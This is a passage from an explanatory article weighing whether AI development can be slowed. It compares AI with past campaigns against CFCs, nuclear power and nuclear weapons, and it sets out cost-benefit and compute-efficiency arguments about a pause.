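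Harrison partly admits the weaknesses of the other cases. Universities ran both geoengineering experiments, and universities are more sensitive to criticism than companies with billions at stake. Harrison concludes that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still led the research. Agreement on CFCs became easier once the chemical company DuPont saw a profitable market for substitutes, whereas frontier models have no obvious substitute. Each country also had a reason to ban CFCs whatever the others did. For the United States alone, the treaty's benefits were worth about $3.5 trillion, against costs of $21 billion.

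Several of the conditions have changed since 2023. Harrison thought AI was easier to restrain than fossil fuels, partly because it had hundreds of millions of users rather than billions, and because OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. AI now has more than a billion users, and each company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Mikhail Samin objected at the time that none of the earlier movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions on lobbying. Harrison replied that Germany's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes had been worth about €73 billion to the electricity companies. That reply is weaker now that AI companies have grown.

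Harrison named the lack of political allies as a main reason for pessimism, but there are now more allies, including sympathetic company leaders, a few prominent senators and representatives, and organised groups aligned with each party.

Even where protest had a large effect, governments have often reconsidered within about 25 years. Harvard formally ended SCoPEx in 2024, but a British government agency agreed the next year to fund small outdoor experiments in cooling the climate. Britain's Conservatives, who had set the country's net zero emissions target in 2019, promised in 2025 to repeal the law that contains it. The EU has loosened its rules for some genetically altered plants.

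### Whether general-purpose technologies can be stopped

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that nobody has stopped a general-purpose technology for long. Such technologies, like electricity or the printing press, lead to many other inventions and spread through the whole economy. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for nearly 300 years, but both societies eventually adopted what they had refused. Suleyman concluded that AI would spread too.

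Harrison gives two replies. First, a technology that spreads in the long run can still be delayed, and even a short delay might matter if people used it to make AI safe. The Ottoman delay lasted more than two centuries. Second, "general-purpose" describes what a technology does once it exists, while the chance of stopping it depends on who is building it. Individual inventors and tinkerers developed many of the earlier examples, whereas frontier AI is built by a handful of companies using equipment that governments can count.

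The list of examples is also biased, because a technology that people stop early never spreads through the economy, so nobody calls it general-purpose. A list of general-purpose technologies will therefore contain almost no successful refusals, however many there were.

Suleyman's argument is still strong against withdrawing AI as a whole, because so many industries would defend it, but it is weaker against limiting the most powerful systems. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for such a limit. Although about ten countries have them, the most powerful bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961, and AI Impacts thinks test bans probably helped stop bombs from getting more powerful. But the armed forces also had little use for larger bombs, whereas nobody expects AI companies to lose interest in more capable models.

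### The nuclear freeze as a model

Some opponents of AI now take the American nuclear freeze campaign as their example. According to Lovely, Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments against individual weapons, and Forsberg believed that a simple demand on both countries would be much more popular.

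That year, activists put the idea on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Reagan also carried. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included Catholic bishops, trade unions, retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget.

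Lovely thinks AI's opponents should copy the nuclear freeze campaign's simple demand and broad coalition. The campaign could also answer the argument about foreign competition, because it asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. By comparison, the data-centre measures of November 2026 drew about 260,000 votes, and none concerned frontier models.

Noah Rothman disagrees in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), recalling that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Critics in the 1980s said it would preserve Soviet advantages and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate. Many of Reagan's admirers still credit his military build-up for the treaties that followed.

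The evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign worked is mixed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea and neither the American nor the Soviet government adopted it. New American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. Yet Reagan, who had suggested that Moscow had manipulated the protesters, later told them "I'm with you". According to Harrison, Reagan also told his secretary of state in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the new ones in Europe. The campaign probably helped, but the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was at least as important, and American protesters had not brought him to power.

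The freeze campaign therefore succeeded for people who wanted arms control, but it did not win the freeze it demanded. An AI movement with the same result might get safety rules and talks with China while companies went on training larger models. The freeze campaign also had an easier task in one respect, because two governments owned nearly all the weapons and each could count the other's missiles by satellite. AI belongs to competing companies, and inspectors would have to locate data centres and check what they are computing.

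### Whether stopping AI would repeat the mistake with nuclear power

Germany burned more coal because it closed its reactors early, and the pollution killed people. Many who regard the closures as a mistake fear that a frightened public would repeat it with AI, giving up large benefits to avoid a small risk. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* also argues that the safety movement's proposals cannot meaningfully reduce the risks. If so, a pause would sacrifice benefits without making AI meaningfully safer.

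The disagreement over delaying AI depends on how large the risk of human extinction is and how much a delay would lower it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who thinks that a pause would achieve nothing, or that the risk is far below 0.075%, will reject it.

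The German case looks different because a reactor accident would have to be at least 15 times as costly as Fukushima to justify the country's exit from nuclear power. So someone can think that Germany was wrong about reactors and that a pause in AI would be right. Geoffrey Miller, who commented on Harrison's essay, supports a pause but also largely supports nuclear power and GM crops. He suggested learning from the methods of the movements against those technologies without sharing their goals.

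Others think that giving up AI would be disastrous. AI Impacts quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but thought it more than 50 percent likely that, without AI, people would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. AI Impacts offers nuclear power as a reassuring counterexample. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth, and no company began building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013. Growth was probably slower as a result, but other industries kept improving and nothing terrible happened.

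The same article considers the fear that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state. Computer scientists keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so a ban that at first covered only a few giant data centres might eventually require inspectors to search people's homes. AI Impacts answers that these discoveries would slow greatly once money and talent left the field.

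How long a ban on large training runs could work depends heavily on how quickly the number of chips needed to train a given model falls. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 advanced chips today. If that number halves every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, and many companies and universities could afford them. If a pause slowed the halving to once every three years, training the model would still take about 10,000 chips after ten years, and governments could probably find everyone who had that many.
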